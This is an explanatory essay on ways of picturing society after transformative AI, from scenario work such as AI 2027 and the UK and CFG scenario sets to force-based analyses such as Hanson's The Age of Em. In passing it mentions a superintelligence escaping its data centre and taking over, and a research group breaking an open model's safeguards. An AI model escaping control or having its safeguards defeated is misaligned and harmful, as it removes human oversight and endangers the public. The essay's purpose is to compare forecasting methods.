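# Detailed scenarios of societies after transformative AI, and analyses of the forces that would shape them

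## What are the two ways of studying a society after advanced AI?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People study what society would be like after such a change in two ways. Some write a scenario, a concrete account of one possible future with actors, events and usually dates. Others analyze forces, arguing from incentives, prices, competition, power or technical limits to general features of the society and leaving most of its details open.

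Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, and superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every task. Neither would necessarily transform society as soon as it arrived, because firms and governments must first put it to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, therefore separates capability, deployment and societal transformation. (Language models drafted most of the report's text, and its human authors checked it.) It cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median for the full automation of labour was 2116. These dates are now old, and prediction markets have moved to the 2030s. The wording of questions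 can shift such answers by ten to fifteen years, so it may explain some of the 69-year gap, but not most of it. Comparing two forecasts therefore requires knowing whether each forecaster meant capability, deployment or societal transformation.

Many analyses of forces end in an equilibrium, a state in which no actor gains by changing only its own behaviour. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026), an Effective Altruism Forum survey of hopeful accounts, gives a simple case. Suppose AI has made everyone far richer, and a group would lose more than it could gain by attacking a cooperative neighbour. Each group then does best by leaving the others alone, and peace holds without anyone enforcing it. If attacking became easy enough to be worthwhile, the equilibrium would disappear. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, written by the organisers of a May 2026 meeting,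 asks the harder question of what the equilibrium would be for political systems in a world that no longer needs humans to run it. An argument that an equilibrium exists doesn't establish how, or whether, society would reach it. According to the forum survey, most positive visions describe the destination but skip the dangerous period when the contest for power is still undecided.

### Who earns an income once AI can do most work?

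Suppose AI can do most of the jobs that employers now pay people to do. The two approaches would study the consequences differently. A scenario writer has to decide what happens next, and to whom. The writer might have the US Congress pass a dividend for displaced workers in 2031, funded by a tax on the use of AI. The following spring, a couple in Ohio who both used to process insurance claims might be living on the dividend and the rent from a spare room.

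The law in that story resembles a real proposal, reported in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026). Bores, then running for federal office, proposed direct payments that would begin if AI displaced American workers on a meaningful scale. A tax on AI consumption, equity in the leading AI firms and changes to the tax code would fund them. A scenario writer who uses such a plan must say whether it passes, in what year, and whether the payment covers the mortgage. The story as told is wrong if any of these claims is wrong.

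L Rudolf L's essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) approaches the same question by analysing forces. Labour here means human mental and physical effort, and capital means money and the things it buys for production, such as factories and data centres. The essay argues that if AI makes capital a general substitute for labour, employers will have less need to pay people, and income will shift towards whoever owns the machines. Its main conclusion is that institutions that no longer depend on human work will have weaker incentives to care about humans, while those who already hold power will become more effective and more entrenched. The essay doesn't set its argument in a particular year or describe specific laws or households.

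Because the argument is conditional, its critics challenged its conditions. One reader of L Rudolf L's essay replied that the outcome depends entirely on whether states keep enforcing today's property rights. Another argued that once labour is cheap, value moves to the next bottleneck in production, so the owners of that bottleneck would gain but owners of capital in general might not. A third pointed out that "capital" covers both cash, which could lose its value, and a nuclear power plant, which could sell electricity to the AI systems. This last objection matters for households, because even if L Rudolf L is right about capital as a whole, a family with its savings in a bank account would still not know whether those savings would keep their value.

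In both approaches, the level of technology does not by itself determine what a society looks like. Two of the five scenarios in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) assume that by 2030 AI matches most humans at most cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth", labour markets adapt, many new roles appear and the economy booms. In "Transformation Economy", AI pushes humans out of most tasks, job losses are widespread and the profits go largely overseas. Institutions account for much of the difference, and they still matter after the money is distributed. *Controlling the capital after AGI*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI trends, compares schemes by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. With a universal basic income, citizens have that control only through their votes for the politicians who tax and regulate firms. A sovereign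 wealth fund, in which the state owns investments for its citizens, gives them slightly more. Two societies could therefore pay a household the same amount but differ in who has the power to stop the payments. An analyst of forces can point this out without choosing a scheme, but a scenario writer has to pick one.

### To predict, to explore or to recommend

Researchers disagree about whether predictions count as scenarios. Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, who were among the first to develop scenarios as a method, would not have counted them. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) includes them because many practitioners do, and sorts scenarios by the question their users want answered: what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a given target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) links these questions to the names predictive, explorative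 and normative. Recent work on AI includes an example of each type.

- To predict: Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 their best guess at how superhuman AI might arrive, which makes it a scenario forecast.
- To explore: the Government Office for Science published five contrasting futures in June 2026 and attached no likelihood to any of them.
- To recommend: Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 a story in which an international deal delays superintelligence until 2040.

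What counts as a failure depends on a scenario's purpose. The British scenario "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows before 2030, would not be a mistake if progress didn't slow, because nobody offered it as a prediction. The same kind of miss would count against a scenario forecast, although an author can call a dated story a best guess and still expect the date to be wrong. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note in November 2025 saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be unlikely if the rest of the probability is spread over many other years.

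*AI 2040* is a mixed case. Larsen and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt their plan, but they do intend their account of what would follow its adoption as a prediction. That prediction can be tested only if governments adopt the plan or something close to it. It would be wrong if the United States and China signed an agreement like the one in the story and events then went quite differently, but the lack of such an agreement by the end of 2029 would not refute anything in the story.

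### Three standards of judgement

Readers can hold either kind of work to three standards, and they are easy to run together.

Accuracy is how closely an author's predictions match what happens. For a forecaster who gives probabilities, it means that events given a 20 per cent chance happen about one time in five. Internal coherence means that all the parts of an account could be true together, and that the people in it have reasons for what they do. If most households have lost their wages and firms still earn record profits from consumer goods, the writer needs to explain who is buying. Usefulness for decisions means that reading the work helps people make better choices.

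*AI 2027* shows why a coherent scenario can still be inaccurate. It has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", which start from roughly the same premises. Both can be coherent, but at most one can happen. Checking for coherence rules out futures that cannot occur, but leaves very many that could.

A scenario can also be useful without being accurate, sometimes by design. The Government Office for Science left all action by the UK government out of its five scenarios for 2030 so that departments could test their own policies against them. British ministers will presumably do something about AI before then, so none of the five is likely to be fully accurate. Sarma and colleagues similarly note that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how probable it is. They also describe the opposite case, in which a forecast is accurate but less useful. A forecaster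 may be right that an event has a 20 per cent chance, but this tells an official little about whether a particular measure would change that chance.

Another complication is that people react to forecasts. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a bank whose customers believe it is about to fail. They withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if its finances were sound. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts: if a forecast of mass unemployment scared a legislature into acting in time, it would turn out false but would still have been very useful.

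Analyses of forces are harder to score for accuracy because a conditional claim can be tested only if its condition comes true. If AI never becomes a general substitute for labour, L Rudolf L's conclusion about power will be untested rather than disproved. This protects authors from some unfair criticism, but it also means a weak argument can go unrefuted for a long time. The reasoning from condition to conclusion therefore needs closer checking than it would if events could soon test the conclusion.

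### Where the approaches mix, and what people disagree about

Few works belong wholly to one approach. *AI 2040* bases its case for an international agreement on an argument about competition. Larsen and colleagues expect that the leading company will have only a small lead and will not slow down alone to reduce the danger. If the leader were far ahead and willing to wait, the case for an agreement would be much weaker. Every scenario writer relies on some such view of what drives people and firms, whether or not the text states it.

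Analysts of forces always have some kind of society in mind. L Rudolf L describes the best case as a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, with AI in place of oil, where children live in their parents' shadow and nobody moves up in society. The description is only a few lines long, but readers argued with it as they would with a scenario. One objected that Roman emperors and medieval lords had also thought their position was permanent, until technological change upset it.

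Sometimes an analysis implies a picture of society only through what it leaves out. Jedlička examines two accounts, by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, in which people gradually lose influence to AI. He argues that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition in both accounts because they include the feedback that makes matters worse and omit the feedback that would slow the decline. He relates this to an old division in the study of society, between searching for general laws and trends and attending to particular events, and he regards the two as complementary. His own evidence is historical analogy, which he calls mainly heuristic. It gives good reason to include strikes, elections and panics in an account of the future, but it cannot show how much they would change the outcome.

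Economists routinely combine the two approaches. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) built long-term scenarios for the United States directly from forces, using different combinations of faster productivity growth, greater inequality, job displacement and a larger share of income for owners of capital. They then asked what each combination would imply for federal debt and for policy. Their scenarios are meant for readers who need budget figures rather than a narrative.

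So the two sides differ in degree, over how much detail the evidence can support and where people should put their effort. Sceptics think the range of possible futures gets harder to map the further ahead we look. To them, a single detailed path suggests more confidence than anyone can justify, even when its author adds a disclaimer. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warned policymakers against using fictional scenarios to predict the effects of AI and other new technologies, and noted that people who do so often move away from thinking in probabilities.

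The defenders of detailed scenarios mostly accept the premise. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their own task impossible and liken it to predicting the course of a third world war, but they give two reasons for attempting it. Writing a complete scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and concrete claims let others check years later who was right. Larsen and colleagues go further and say that most proposals for AI policy fail under scenario scrutiny, that is, when someone tries to write a plausible, detailed future in which the proposal works. If they are right, detailed scenarios are useful for finding errors even if most of the particulars turn out false. Their value then depends on whether they expose errors that a general argument would have missed, and enough of them to outweigh the false confidence they may create in readers.

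Writing a long scenario also takes time that a team could use to develop measures that would hold up in many futures, or to talk with the officials who would have to carry them out. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to structure a range of scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. This eases the dispute over accuracy but does not settle the one over effort, since someone still has to decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make each one.

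## How are detailed scenarios built?

Scenario writing grew out of Cold War strategy. Herman Kahn pioneered it at RAND in the 1960s, and Pierre Wack later made it famous at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) traces its spread through business to the oil crisis of 1973, when Shell had planned with scenarios and coped far better than its competitors. Wack published two articles on the method in 1985, so the account of its best-known success covers only one company and comes from one of the method's own practitioners.

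People who write scenarios about AI differ mainly in what they take as given. Some take the present as given and write forward from it. Others start from a list of unknowns, an end state, or the rules of a game. The writer's preferences can influence the scenario in each case, but at different points.

### Writing forward from the present

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the *AI 2027* team, wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) on his own, one year at a time. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. Each year raised questions that he had to answer in the next. Once everybody in the story was talking to chatbots, for example, he had to consider what people would ask them. He described his reasoning to the journalist Jasmine Sun in an interview, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (2025). People would ask the chatbots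 about their feelings, companies would train them to give dull official answers, and users would then demand more personality. Kokotajlo says he would not have thought of this without going year by year. He also admitted in the scenario that he had to make up many of the details.

*AI 2027* used the same procedure with more people and more evidence. Kokotajlo estimates that the 2021 piece took him two months at half-time, and that *AI 2027* took five people more than half a year of full-time work. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They extrapolated trends, for instance in the computing power available to AI companies, and ran about 25 tabletop exercises in which people play the governments and companies involved. More than 100 people commented on drafts,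 including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens of technical specialists.

The war games helped most where the writers could no longer extrapolate from trends. When they reached the strangest parts of 2027, they stopped to run several games and took ideas from what the players did. They considered turning one game into the scenario, but decided to write their own.

In one game, players proposed having their AI systems design a reliable lie detector. Kokotajlo's team thought AI researchers slightly better than humans and fifty times as fast could probably do this. Until then, neither the American nor the Chinese president could be sure that the other would keep to a treaty. The lie detector made a treaty feasible, because each side could question the other's leaders every day about cheating. The president also tested officials at home. Many turned out to be disloyal, and a coup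 and a countercoup followed.

Kokotajlo gives another example from an unpublished scenario he wrote while working at OpenAI. Suppose one company is a few months ahead when AI starts to improve itself very quickly. Its competitors can no longer expect to win the race, so they now have an incentive to raise the alarm about safety and call for regulation and transparency.

The lie-detector story depends on a guess about technology that no game could test, so it shows only what might follow if the guess were right. The point about lagging companies is better supported because it is an argument from incentives. Writing a story helped Kokotajlo find this argument, but readers can assess it without believing in any particular company or date.

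Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first, without trying to reach any particular outcome. They then wrote a second ending, the slowdown, because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome, and this took several attempts. So they had decided that the second ending would be hopeful before they knew how events would lead there.

Authors' preferences enter this procedure mostly when they choose among the plausible continuations at each step. In *AI 2027* this matters most for politics. The team had detailed quantitative forecasts of computing power and the speed of AI progress, but nothing comparable for elections or laws. It asked people in Washington, found that nobody knew, and had JD Vance win the presidency in 2028. Kokotajlo told Sun that readers shouldn't make too much of this. As he remembers it, an earlier draft had SB 1047, a Californian AI safety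 bill, become law. The bill failed, and the published version has no meaningful regulation. The scenario presents figures from models and guesses about elections in the same confident prose, which the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote to be more engaging.

The war games only partly check these choices, because the authors also choose where a game starts. The *About Us* page of AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, describes the exercise it offers to other groups. The game starts in the scenario's April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and China has stolen a copy. Eight to fourteen people play for four hours, and most games end in superintelligence. Because the players start with such advanced AI, that outcome is weak evidence that superintelligence is near. We may learn more from the games about how governments would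 react to it.

Scenarios by outsiders could be a better check, and the team has tried to get them. It offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast and $100 for finding an error. A contest drew about 15 entries, most of which Kokotajlo thought poor. He marked down as implausible one in which life goes on as normal until a superintelligence breaks out of its data centre and takes over, and another in which a speech by the Pope leads to global governance. He may well be right, but he judged them by the same sense of plausibility that shaped *AI 2027*, so the contest is unlikely to reveal any errors in that sense.

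### Combining critical uncertainties

A single path leaves out most of what could happen. Planners who want to cover more start from critical uncertainties, factors that are both influential and hard to predict. They choose possible outcomes for each factor, combine them, discard the combinations that don't make sense and write up a few of the rest. The combining and discarding is called morphological analysis.

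The British Government Office for Science first did this for AI in 2023, with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics) and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every other and eliminated implausible or incoherent combinations, leaving 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

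For its June 2026 scenarios, the Office kept most of this framework but separated job displacement from adoption, since people can use AI widely without it replacing many workers. It now scores six uncertainties from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier" both score 1 for capability but differ in who has the technology. In "Slow Burn", access is moderately wide, defences mostly keep up with attacks and AI does little for growth. In "Open Frontier", open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, nearly catch up with private ones. More countries and companies share in the gains, but attackers also get tools that defenders struggle to match.

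The team makes its first judgements before combining any scores, when it decides what the ends of each scale mean. A score of 1 for capability still means AI that is substantially more capable than the systems of 2026, and a 1 for adoption still means widespread use, so no combination could produce a future in which AI stops improving or most people stop using it. The Office also generally assumed that more capable AI would lead to more adoption, although it acknowledges that laws, culture or lack of access could prevent this.

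Scenario builders also have to decide how to mix good and bad futures. The Office added its boom scenario, "Augmented Growth", to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. That is sensible in a set meant for testing policies, but it means that the proportion of good futures in the set is not a guide to how likely a good future is.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has explained its method in more detail. CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) has five scenarios with two endings each. It presents them on two axes: whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. These axes are a simplified map of a larger exercise. In a separate account of its method, CFG explains that it began with 25 factors, cut them to nine and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One question is whether AI can make AI research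 at least three times as fast. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The team then looked at pairs and triplets of answers and removed sets that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, giving four examples.

| Combination that CFG removed | CFG's reason | How many of the 512 have it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does not greatly speed up AI research, and nobody knows how to keep very capable AI to its developers' goals | Less capable AI makes the missing method less important | 128 |
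| One developer is at least a year ahead of all others, the American lead over China is under a year, and there is no international agreement | The two leads cannot both exist | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models exist, and large-scale misuse does not occur | Futures with misuse matter more to policymakers | 128 |
| The US and Chinese governments race each other, and AI does not greatly speed up AI research | Governments would not treat such AI as a security priority | 128 |

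Some combinations fall under more than one rule, so the four rules together would leave 210 of the 512. The team grouped the remaining combinations by similarity and aimed for no more than about ten stories, to avoid overwhelming readers. Most of the reduction therefore came from judgements about which differences mattered rather than from logic.

Even the rule about the two leads, the only one of the four that looks like pure logic, assumes that the leading developer is American. If an American developer is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China can't be under a year. But if a Chinese developer is a year ahead, the Americans have no lead, and on a literal reading both answers can be yes. The rule therefore also removes futures in which a Chinese company is far ahead and no agreement exists.

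The rule about open-weight models could mislead readers more. CFG says it dropped the harmless version to keep the number of scenarios manageable and because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy, not because the harmless version was unlikely. Someone who reads only the scenarios won't know this, and could conclude that powerful open models always lead to disaster. "Open Frontier" might seem to confirm this, since misuse is widespread there too, but finding open models paired with misuse in two sets of scenarios does not provide two pieces of evidence that the pairing is likely.

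CFG's choice of the nine factors also affected how fully its scenarios could describe society. CFG left out job loss because it is a consequence of what AI can do, and public backlash because it is a cause that works through other factors. This avoids double counting, but two futures with the same technology and very different labour markets would count as one. The Government Office for Science, by contrast, gave job displacement its own scale.

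The two endings of the "Plateau" scenario split at a single event. Progress stalls in 2026, and in 2027 the leading AI company makes a last attempt with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. In "A bright winter", the result disappoints, investors leave, and people slowly get used to cheap, modest and useful tools. In "Decentralised mayhem", the attempt works. Another company releases an open-weight model of similar ability, a research group breaks its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms shops, logistics networks and local governments. Because both endings share the same history up to the attempt, the scenario is useful for discussing what a government should prepare before it knows the outcome. CFG gives no likelihood for either ending.

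CFG revised its scenarios after consulting 20 experts. The early drafts assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict. Some experts suggested a long standoff between rival blocs instead, and CFG wrote an ending for each possibility. The group excluded people with direct ties to industry, but it included Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland from *AI 2027*, and CFG used that project's projections of computing power as a benchmark. Agreement between the two works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

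### Starting from the destination, or from the rules

Worldbuilding means constructing an imaginary world in enough detail that stories can take place in it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran a *Worldbuilding competition* that asked entrants to do this for 2045 and offered up to $100,000 in prizes. The organisers set much of what the 2045 world had to be like. AGI had to have existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China had to be in an uneasy balance of power, without any major war or other global catastrophe, and the world could not be dystopian.

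Entrants had to explain how the world got there in a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with two events and one statistic for each year. They also wrote two short accounts of a day in somebody's life, answered set questions, and added a piece of art, music or video. The organisers received entries from 144 teams in 44 countries and chose 20 finalists. Combining a timeline with accounts of ordinary days is useful because entrants have to describe both causes and consequences. For example, if a law in the timeline gives everyone an income in 2036, somebody in 2045 has to be living on that income.

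The contest's rules, which required AGI by 2040, make the entries poor evidence about what is likely, and the organisers said that worldbuilding is not prediction. "Hall of Mirrors", which won a third prize, describes a world in which one AGI exists under strict quarantine, narrower AI keeps people in separate media bubbles, and most office work has become office politics. Its main author, Michael Vassar, said on the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* podcast that his best guess was much slower progress towards AGI. He called it "extremely contrived" for AGI to arrive even as fast as in his story and for people to handle it well enough to survive.

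Vassar also said he had wanted his team's scenario to include an openly fraudulent election in 2032 that made the comedian Jon Stewart president. He thought something like this could really happen, but a co-author found it too political, and the team dropped it. Readers of the finished entry can't know that the team cut an event for being controversial even though one member thought it realistic. Larger teams have to negotiate more of these choices. The Future of Life Institute partly attributes the realistic messiness of "Core Central", a second-prize winner written by seven academics, to the way they worked out a shared world.

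Writers can also start a scenario without a fixed ending and rely on critics to keep it realistic. *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI, asked people to write short future histories, collect comments on their realism, revise them and repeat until the criticism died down. *What 2026 looks like* began in one of the project's workshops. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) gave examples of questions critics might ask, such as whether the US government would step in at a certain point, or why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI.

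Such questions are good at exposing a government that stays passive only for the sake of the plot. But critics can run out of objections either because the story has become realistic or because they share the author's assumptions. AI Impacts also said that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased selection of stories. Contributors wrote about whatever futures occurred to them, so the collection reflects what they could imagine more than the full range of possibilities.

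In role-play, the writer no longer controls everyone in the story. Avin (2024), in *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, surveyed methods ranging from novels and opinion polls to video games, and found none that reliably predicts the future of AI. Novelists and film-makers need to entertain, prefer robots to invisible software, and rarely face consequences for being wrong. Specialists know more, but each tends to see only part of the problem. Avin concluded that realistic role-play deserved more attention, because people with different knowledge can explore a future together. But a game needs skilled facilitators, and gaps in the players' knowledge can slow or derail it.

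Avin then helped to build such a game. Intelligence Rising began in 2018 as a free-form exercise and acquired fixed rules the following year. Players act as governments, such as those of the United States and China, and companies, such as Google and Baidu, all trying to develop radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

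Several storylines recurred. Companies stressed safety when they talked to governments but often neglected it internally. Players stole each other's models and formed blocs along national lines. Multiple teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, and a losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying it. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete.

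The rules put every group in conditions resembling a race, so it is unsurprising that most groups raced. Details that a race does not require, such as a company telling its government one thing and doing another, are better evidence of how players chose to act. An outside specialist led the interviews, but the evidence is still limited to what the game's three senior facilitators remembered and thought important. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, which gives its designers a reason to keep those risks prominent. Players also cannot always behave like the people they represent. Even American participants found it hard to switch quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

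### How far the stories go

Most of these works cover the transition in much more detail than the society that would follow it. The British scenarios describe 2030 and add a few points about developments towards 2040, with a warning that outcomes become much more uncertain by then. Both endings of "Plateau" stop in 2029. The recurring storylines of Intelligence Rising are about the contest to build transformative AI and hardly cover how people live afterwards.

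When a scenario is written forward in time, errors in earlier periods carry over into later ones. The AI Futures Project starts its war games in April 2027 because that is the last point in its scenario that feels anything like a robust prediction. The interesting questions about a settled society, such as who owns what and how people spend their days, concern later periods.

Hopeful accounts are especially short of detail. Kokotajlo told Sun that the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* was, ironically, the most comprehensive positive vision of an AI future, because so few people had written one. He wants optimists to explain how developers would make AI safe and who would decide on its goals. The worldbuilding contest produced pictures of daily life in 2045, but its rules stipulated that the dangerous years had gone well. Robin Hanson avoids the problem differently in *The Age of Em*, by assuming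 a single technology and using standard social science to work out what society would form around it.

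## Can a whole society be worked out from standard social science?

In *The Age of Em*, Robin Hanson (2016) assumes a technology called the brain emulation, or em. He defines an em as a computing device that closely mimics the signals in one particular human brain, and so has that person's habits and mental style. An em made from a tax lawyer would know tax law and tell the same jokes she does. Building an em would require a detailed scan of her brain, models of how brain cells behave and a powerful enough computer.

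Most of the book depends on what people could do with such a device. They could copy it, skills and memories included, onto any spare hardware, and run it faster or slower at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. Hanson assumes they couldn't redesign it much, because nobody yet understands brains well enough to make more than a limited set of tweaks. He also assumes that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, which leaves plenty of work for ems.

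### From cheap copies to crowded cities

Suppose em tax lawyers earn ten times what it costs to run one. Whoever controls the copying can rent another computer, make another lawyer and keep the difference. This stays profitable until the extra lawyers push pay down to just above the running cost. A single supplier could hold back copies to keep pay high, so wages fall this far only if suppliers compete. Hanson estimates that once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful mental tweaks, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. He calls such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output.

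How far wages stayed above subsistence would matter a great deal to the ems. In his review of the book, *The Age of Em* (Bayesian Investor, 2016), Peter McCluskey asked whether the margin would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent, and thought Hanson hinted at 50. An em with a 50 per cent margin could save or take time off, but an em with 1 per cent could do very little of either. Human workers couldn't live on such wages and would have to retire. As a group, though, they would own nearly everything at the start, and their investments would grow with the economy.

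Competition also determines whose brains employers copy. If the best tax lawyer and the fiftieth-best cost the same to run, few employers will want the fiftieth. Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of about 1,000 people, as exceptional as today's heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said copies would be made of the best few hundred. A typical em has lived 50 or more subjective years and might work 12 hours a day. Most of the work is done by "spurs", copies that start in the morning and end or retire by the evening. Spurs cut costs by a factor of two or three but can't carry what they learn into the next day.

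Hanson concludes that most ems would live in a few huge, dense cities, with cooling pipes taking up roughly half the volume. A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed. A signal moving at the speed of light takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to travel 15 kilometres and back, which such an em experiences as a tenth of a second. Conversation begins to lag over longer distances, so ems have a reason to live close together. They also meet in virtual reality and so cause little traffic, which removes one of the main limits on the size of cities today.

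Copying also speeds up growth. Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years, and it can build machines much faster than it can raise and train workers. In an em economy, factories can make both. Hanson's colleague Caplan (2016) quotes the book's two estimates of how fast such an economy could double. The first is based on a 3D printer that can print half its own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. The second is based on the assumption that the growth rate will jump by about as much as it did when farming replaced foraging and when industry replaced farming, which gives a doubling time of one week to one month. Hanson uses one month in the rest of the book, and at that rate the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. Running ems faster adds little to growth, since one em at 1,000 times human speed costs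 about as much as 1,000 ems at normal speed.

### Describing the outcome before trying to change it

Hanson takes the premise as given and applies what specialists in many fields already agree on. He works out signal delays from physics, cities from urban economics, and personalities from research on productive workers. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he argues that there are no data about the future, so forecasters can only use theory drawn from past data. He asks critics to imagine giving tenured social scientists the same task and to rank him among them. He wants them to judge his hundreds of forecasts by what widely accepted theory implies once the premise is granted, not by whether ems are likely or the result is pleasant.

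He also wants to know what would happen by default before asking what anyone should change, so the book's policy advice comes near the end. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argued that people trying to shape the future could know much more than they realise about what is likely to happen. Among other things, he recommends speeding up the modelling of brain cells. If computing power is the last thing needed, people will see ems coming and many groups will be able to make them. If cell models come last, ems could arrive without warning, and only a few groups could have them.

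Hanson usually assumes competitive markets and little regulation, and he chooses some assumptions because they simplify the analysis. He accepts that strong global limits on copying could keep wages up, but thinks they would need surveillance that is hard to manage. Humans would still write the laws and own almost everything when the first ems appeared, so it is a large assumption that they would do little with that power.

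In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of futures that meet his key assumptions, and in at least 5 per cent of all futures. He has since raised the second figure to 80 per cent in his post *Why Age of Em Will Happen*. He gives much lower odds of a completely accurate forecast, less than one in a thousand according to Fitch's interview with him, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. This is unsurprising for a book with so many details that could be wrong. Musgrave (2016), in *Robin Hanson, The Age of Em*, thought the book showed what social science could contribute to understanding the future, even though its details were "(amply) debatable".

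### Whom would employers copy?

Bryan Caplan, also an economist at George Mason University, is the book's most persistent critic, but he accepts its central argument about wages. He writes in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that Malthus's model has failed for humans for centuries but would apply once people could copy minds like software. He disagrees with Hanson about which minds they would copy. Owners could choose from all of humanity, so he expects them to pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. If he is right, much of what Hanson writes about friendship, politics and love describes people whom nobody would copy.

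In July 2016 Caplan explained why he also expects most ems to be slaves. Most people wouldn't see ems as human, so the law wouldn't protect them, and the humans who made the first ems would set the terms. He thinks the only selfish reason not to enslave a worker is that the owner doesn't know how much the worker can do. Copying solves this problem, because an owner can threaten a few dozen copies, see what they achieve, and punish any other copy that does less. Docile ems would be unlikely to revolt. Caplan doubts that ems would be conscious, so he regards this as a great outcome for humanity.

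Hanson writes in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem to work only for the most routine and physical jobs. He thinks the best comparison for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today, whom nobody would expect to do better under torture. In *The Future of Slavery*, he reviewed research on the economics of slavery and found that owners often gave slaves in complex jobs more discretion and let them keep some income. He adds that the first ems would come from successful volunteers, who wouldn't let a scanner destroy their brains if they expected slavery.

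The argument about volunteers offers little protection, because Hanson himself notes that if slavery is legal, copies of a single enslaved em could fill a whole sector. The dispute therefore depends on whether coercion is profitable, and social scientists have too little consensus on that for the method to apply. An Econlib article describes the long dispute over Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman's claim in 1974 that slave plantations were 40 per cent more efficient than free farms in the North. Hornbeck and Logan (2025) calculate that emancipation brought the United States gains worth a 4 to 35 per cent rise in productivity, even though output fell, because they count the costs that slavery imposed on enslaved people. So slavery can be disastrous for society as a whole and still be profitable for the owners, who make the decision in Caplan's argument.

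Hanson's review was also hasty in places. It put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but the 1860 census counted roughly a third of the people in the slave states as enslaved. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the blogger Bradley Hansen (2016) objected that some of the review's statements were wrong and others contestable. He began with the passage containing that figure.

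Supervision is a problem for Caplan's argument. In a comment on his post, McCluskey pointed out that a human who checked on ordinary ems once a day would see them about once every three or four years of their time. Other ems could supervise them, but an em manager would find it hard to believe that ems have no feelings. Caplan's best example of coerced talent is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution if they failed. Their case shows that fear can motivate creative people in some circumstances, but not that it would usually work better than pay and ambition.

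In June 2016, before Hanson reviewed the research on slavery, he and Caplan tried to measure how much of the book depends on their disagreement. In reply to a challenge from Hanson, Caplan argued that no standard theory predicts who would become an em, so at least 90 per cent of the book's details were wrong if owners chose robot-like people. Hanson asked him to check five random pages. Caplan checked them quotation by quotation, arguing for instance that doing a bad job for their human creators would disturb ems more than "life events", and then lowered his estimate to 80 per cent.

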